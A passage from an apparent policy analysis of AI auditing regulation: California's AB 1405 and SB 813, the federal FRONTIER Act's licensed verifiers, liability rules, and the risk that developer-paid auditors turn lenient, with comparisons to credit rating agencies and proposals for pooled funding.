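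The agency will therefore learn about most bad audits only if somebody complains. New York City relied on complaints to enforce its hiring law and received very few. California does at least bar auditors from silencing or punishing employees who report bad audits, and those employees are the people most likely to know about them. The agency can remove an auditor from the register after giving it a chance to correct the fault, and can refer the case to the attorney general, but the statute sets no fine of its own.

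### Separate rules for accountants

Licensed accountants can mostly follow their profession's rules instead. AB 1405 treats them as meeting its independence and competence standards if they comply with California's accountancy law and the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants' code of conduct and attestation standards. An earlier version of the bill did not include this exemption.

The exemption also covers any further professional standards the agency adopts. If the agency lengthened the 12-month bar to three years, for example, the change apparently would not apply to accountants. If the agency finds that an accountant in good standing has broken the law, it must notify the state's accountancy board, which investigates under its own procedures and reports back.

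There is a reasonable case for this, since accountants already have examinations, written standards and a regulator, and other AI auditors have none of these. The accountants' code also requires professional competence, so a firm that audited an AI developer without any AI specialists would presumably breach it. But an accountancy board is poorly placed to judge whether a firm's specialists tested a model properly. AB 1405, unlike Britain's 1948 Act, keeps the market open to non-accountants, but the agency can tighten the rules for them alone.

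### Designated verifiers and the weight of an audit in court

SB 813 creates a higher, voluntary tier in which auditors can apply to become designated IVOs. The agency decides whether an applicant has the expertise. Under the statute, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the agency must consider at least whether the applicant can assess an AI system's risks, has enough technical staff, manages conflicts of interest, and is free from the control of the companies it assesses. IVOs may accept market-rate fees from those companies, but not fees that depend on the result.

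The legislature assigned an agency to write the detailed tests and gave it a deadline. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation. In these, it must consider faults such as misleading audit reports, conflicts of interest and poor cybersecurity.

The companies under assessment will have some influence over the tests, because the agency has to consult working groups that include their engineers as well as safety experts. The engineers know the systems well, and criteria written without them might be impractical. But they also have a reason to prefer tests their own models would pass, so it matters how many safety experts the agency appoints alongside them.

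Each IVO must report yearly to the agency and the legislature on its methods and changes in its funding, but it does not have to report what it found at any company.

Earlier drafts offered developers a much larger reward for using an approved assessor. Suppose an AI agent damages a customer's property and the customer sues the developer:

- In the first AI version of the bill, certification of the model by an approved private body was an affirmative defence. The developer could defeat the claim by proving that the model had a certificate at the time.
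- In the next version, the court would presume that a developer with a certificate had taken reasonable care, but the customer could bring evidence that it had not.
- Under the enacted law, an audit that followed an approved standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

The final version is the safest for the public, because a lenient assessor can no longer grant immunity from lawsuits. It also gives developers much less reason to hire an IVO. According to a law-firm guide published by Mondaq, an audit may offer some protection in court, but the clause's exact meaning is unclear.

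The clause refers to an audit that "has been performed", without requiring that the developer passed it. A customer's lawyer could presumably also use a bad report against the developer. A developer that ignored a list of serious faults might be worse off in court than one that had never asked for an audit. Developers that expect a poor result therefore have a reason to avoid voluntary audits, even though their models most need auditing.

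### When the Californian rules begin

On 18 September Newsom ordered the agency to move faster. Summaries have muddled the new dates, and the Mondaq guide gives both 1 May and 1 December 2027 for the register. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) settles the matter:

- The agency must publish the IVO criteria by 1 May 2027, instead of 1 January 2028.
- It must set up the register and begin issuing registration numbers by 1 December 2027, instead of 1 January 2029.
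- The ban on unregistered auditors still begins on 1 January 2029, because the order does not mention that section.

Auditors will thus be able to register up to 13 months before they have to. Most of AB 1405's duties apply only to registered auditors, so a firm that registers early accepts restrictions that its competitors can avoid until 2029. Clients may still prefer a registered firm.

Both earlier deadlines fall after Newsom leaves office. His successor, Xavier Becerra, could withdraw the order, which would give the agency until the dates in the statutes.

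### The FRONTIER Act's two kinds of examination

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July with two other Republicans and three Democrats. On 9 September LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed only the bill's introduction and its referral to two House committees.

The bill sorts companies by revenue and by spending on AI development over the previous three years. A "large" frontier developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion. A "very large" one has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion. Illinois counts only revenue, so a developer with $60 million in revenue and $2 billion in spending over three years would need an audit under the federal bill but not in Illinois.

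The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require every large developer to hire a third party each year to audit its compliance with its own framework. It takes most of this clause from Illinois, including the odd competence test based on whom the auditor has hired, but it fixes two of the worst gaps. Auditors could question staff and examine systems as well as read records. The Commerce Department would also set minimum requirements for frameworks, so a developer could no longer be sure of a good result just by promising very little.

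The drafting is inconsistent about who would see the full audit report. One clause gives Commerce and the attorney general access only to a version with the developer's redactions. Another requires the developer to send Commerce an unredacted copy of anything it redacts before publication. Together, they would give the full report to Commerce but not to the attorney general, who brings the enforcement cases.

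Very large developers would also need an IVO licensed by Commerce, which would judge whether their safeguards are adequate. The assessment would cover models that a company uses only internally. The IVO could demand records, systems and interviews, and the developer's security restrictions would have to be "narrowly tailored" to protecting its secrets. The process would run as follows:

1. At least every six months, the IVO sends a report to Commerce and the developer simultaneously.
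2. Within 14 days, the developer tells the IVO what it has done, or intends to do, about the recommended corrections.
3. Within another seven days, the IVO gives a signed opinion on whether that is enough.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends Commerce its response, including the IVO's opinion, and publishes a redacted copy of the report.

Simultaneous delivery is a good rule because it would stop a developer from holding back the finished report or negotiating over it before the government saw it. Commerce could also order extra assessments to "reproduce or validate" an IVO's findings. These could work much like the colleges' repeat readings in Gujarat, though the bill does not require them to be random or even regular.

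### What a licensed verifier would decide

An IVO would have to judge whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as mitigation adequate to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the likelihood and size of each.

A model can pass this test even if its developer has skipped a safeguard worth far more than it costs. Suppose a model is expected to bring benefits worth $50 billion a year and has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion a year, so the benefits are five times as large and the model passes. A $100 million safeguard that halved the risk would prevent an expected $5 billion in damage a year, but the model passes without it. The test compares the model's total benefits with its total risk, while a careful assessor would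 also ask whether further precautions were worth their cost. Commerce could address this in the minimum requirements it must write for assessments.

The estimates will also be very uncertain. An IVO that put the chance of disaster at one in 100 would calculate expected damage of $100 billion a year and fail the same model. Nobody has good data to choose between the two figures, so an assessor who wanted to please a client could easily justify the lower one.

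If an IVO found the safeguards inadequate, the developer would have to respond, but the bill does not clearly require it to make the corrections. The developer could write that it disagreed and planned to do nothing. The IVO would then write that this was inadequate, and both opinions would go to Commerce. The bill requires Commerce to make rules about "circumstances mandating corrective action", which might cover such a case, but the phrase appears among the rules for IVOs and may apply only to them.

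Commerce would have stronger powers in an emergency. An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. According to Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary renewed the final order on a new finding. A developer could challenge an order at a hearing and then in court. These powers would not help much with a serious danger that was not yet imminent.

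### Licences, immunity and the yearly market review

Commerce could license an IVO only if it found that the IVO was independent of the AI industry and that every element of its assessment plan was adequate. Commerce would have to revoke the licence if the IVO lost that independence, if its methods became obsolete, or if models it had verified fell short of acceptable mitigation. In the last case, the IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer did not carry out.

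This threat gives an IVO a strong reason to report faults, because a written warning protects its licence. It might also encourage IVOs to list every conceivable fault, which would make it hard for Commerce to pick out the important ones.

But the bill would protect IVOs from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes. Victims could sue only for death or serious physical injury caused by an IVO's wilful misconduct, and would need clear and convincing evidence. Companies that lost billions of dollars in a cyberattack could recover nothing from an IVO that had carelessly approved the model. TÜV Rheinland would probably not have been liable for the PIP implants under such a rule, since French courts found it at fault without finding that it meant to harm anyone.

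IVOs probably need some protection from liability. A small firm could not insure itself against a catastrophe that did $10 billion in damage, and few firms would enter the market if one mistake could bankrupt them. A cap on damages, at perhaps ten times the yearly fee, would have protected IVOs without removing nearly all their liability for carelessness.

The bill's independence test would also be hard to meet, because an IVO must be independent of the AI industry even though developers choose it and presumably pay it. Commerce would have to write rules on conflicts of interest and funding that kept IVOs independent under this arrangement. The Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, would report every year on how many IVOs existed, whether they could meet demand and what threatened their independence. Illinois has nothing comparable to these reports, which Congress could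 use to find out, before any disaster, whether the scheme was failing.

### The White House Accord and California's November report

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reported that it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit. It sets no criteria for choosing the external auditor, so a company can honour it by hiring any auditor to examine whatever the company chooses. OpenAI cited the Accord in support of the November agreements whose terms it had negotiated itself.

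California's advisers went much further in the report *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) sets out the main recommendations. Under these, the state would write baseline safety standards, and companies would need independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment. The state could order a shutdown in an emergency and could limit the use of AI to design more powerful AI.

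According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the report also recommended that California license IVOs and revoke the licences of those without enough independence or expertise. It suggested the state consider assigning auditors to companies, and extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees. Most of this would require new laws, and legislators could not introduce bills until 7 December.

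Congress could stop California from acting on these recommendations. The FRONTIER Act would bar states from placing new duties on AI developers in third-party auditing, independent verification and several related areas, and its sponsors' summary names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets. Most of AB 1405 might survive because it regulates auditors rather than developers, but a California law requiring developers to accept state-chosen auditors probably would not.

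### Competing verifiers and the credit rating agencies

Fathom, an organisation that campaigns for independent verification of AI, welcomed the federal bill. It was also the official source of California's SB 813, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argues that AI is hard to measure and changes faster than any law, so detailed rules would soon be out of date. He wants government to set the goal and license competing verifiers, who would improve their methods to win business. Gillian Hadfield, a professor who works on legal systems for AI and one of Newsom's four advisers, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have made a similar case for what they call regulatory markets.

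Freedman is probably right that fixed methods would quickly become outdated. But competition improves a service only if the buyer wants it to be good, and a developer may prefer a verifier who finds few problems.

Credit rating agencies are a worrying precedent. American regulators recognised competing agencies, and the firms that sold mortgage securities chose and paid them. A seller who disliked one agency's opinion could try another, so an agency could win business by being lenient. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later collapsed.

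Fathom replies that the bill would set one public standard for all verifiers and hold them accountable for real-world outcomes. This is partly right, because an IVO would report directly to Commerce and could lose its licence for approving unsafe models. Rating agencies faced no comparable threat from a regulator monitoring each rating.

However, outcomes are weak evidence of an IVO's quality when disasters are rare. Suppose a strict IVO's client has a one in 200 chance of a catastrophe each year, and a lenient IVO's client has a one in 50 chance. After five years, the strict IVO has about a 98% chance of a clean record, and the lenient one about 90%. Since both would probably have clean records, Commerce would have to study smaller incidents or have a second IVO repeat some of the work to tell them apart.

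The small number of customers also weakens the case for competition. If five developers needed IVOs and five IVOs shared the work equally, each IVO would depend on a single client for all its income from these assessments. With two IVOs, each would have two or three clients and would lose less of that income if one left. But developers would then have little choice, and Commerce might hesitate to revoke a licence if that left only one IVO.

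Verifiers could be in short supply at the start. The bill's deadline for hiring an IVO falls one year after Commerce licenses the first one that has room for a client. On a literal reading, licensing a single small IVO with room for one client would start the one-year period for every very large developer. Those that could not find an IVO in time would risk penalties of up to $1 million a day. Commerce could avoid this by licensing several IVOs at once, IVOs could subcontract some of the work, or Congress could rewrite the clause.

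Government staff could do the assessments instead, as Stein and colleagues recommended for the most sensitive tests. But they would depend on politicians, and the bill's licensing official would be an appointee of the Secretary of Commerce. Advocates of private verifiers also argue that government cannot keep up with the technology. Yet Commerce would have to judge whether every element of an IVO's plan was adequate, which requires much of the expertise needed to do the assessments. Its licences will not mean very much unless it can hire people with that expertise, and those people could do some of the testing themselves.

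Licensing also does little to stop assessors from doing the minimum, which Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology expects when assessments exist only to satisfy a law. An IVO that chooses its own methods can respond to new risks, but it can also settle on a cheap routine that Commerce has already approved. A good assessor needs enough freedom and money to go beyond the routine, and a client that pays for the work has little reason to offer either.

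### Assignment and pooled funding

If the state assigned auditors, they would no longer need to please a developer to be hired again. The Gujarat experiment gives some support for this, though it tested assignment together with other changes.

Assignment works less well if the developer still negotiates the fee, because the developer could offer too little for a thorough audit or dispute every extra day of work. The usual remedy is pooled funding, in which developers pay into a common fund and somebody else pays the auditors. Suppose five developers each pay $3 million a year into a fund run by the state. The state could then spend $5 million on auditing the company with the most dangerous models and $2.5 million on each of the others, and no auditor would have to negotiate its fee with the company it examined.

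Paying auditors from a fund would not be enough on its own either, because a developer that still chose its auditor could choose a lenient one.

Neither the Californian laws nor the federal bill sets up such a fund. The November report proposed a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay auditors, but the money would go to CalCompute, a public computing project. At a hypothetical rate of 10%, a $1 million audit would cost the developer $1.1 million, and the auditor would still receive $1 million. The surcharge would also give developers a slightly stronger reason to keep their audits small. A levy based on a developer's revenue would not have this effect, because the developer would pay the same however much auditing it received.

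A developer could fairly object to an assigned auditor that had poor information security or also advised a competitor. The state could let the developer reject an auditor if it gave such reasons in writing, as long as the state picked the replacement.
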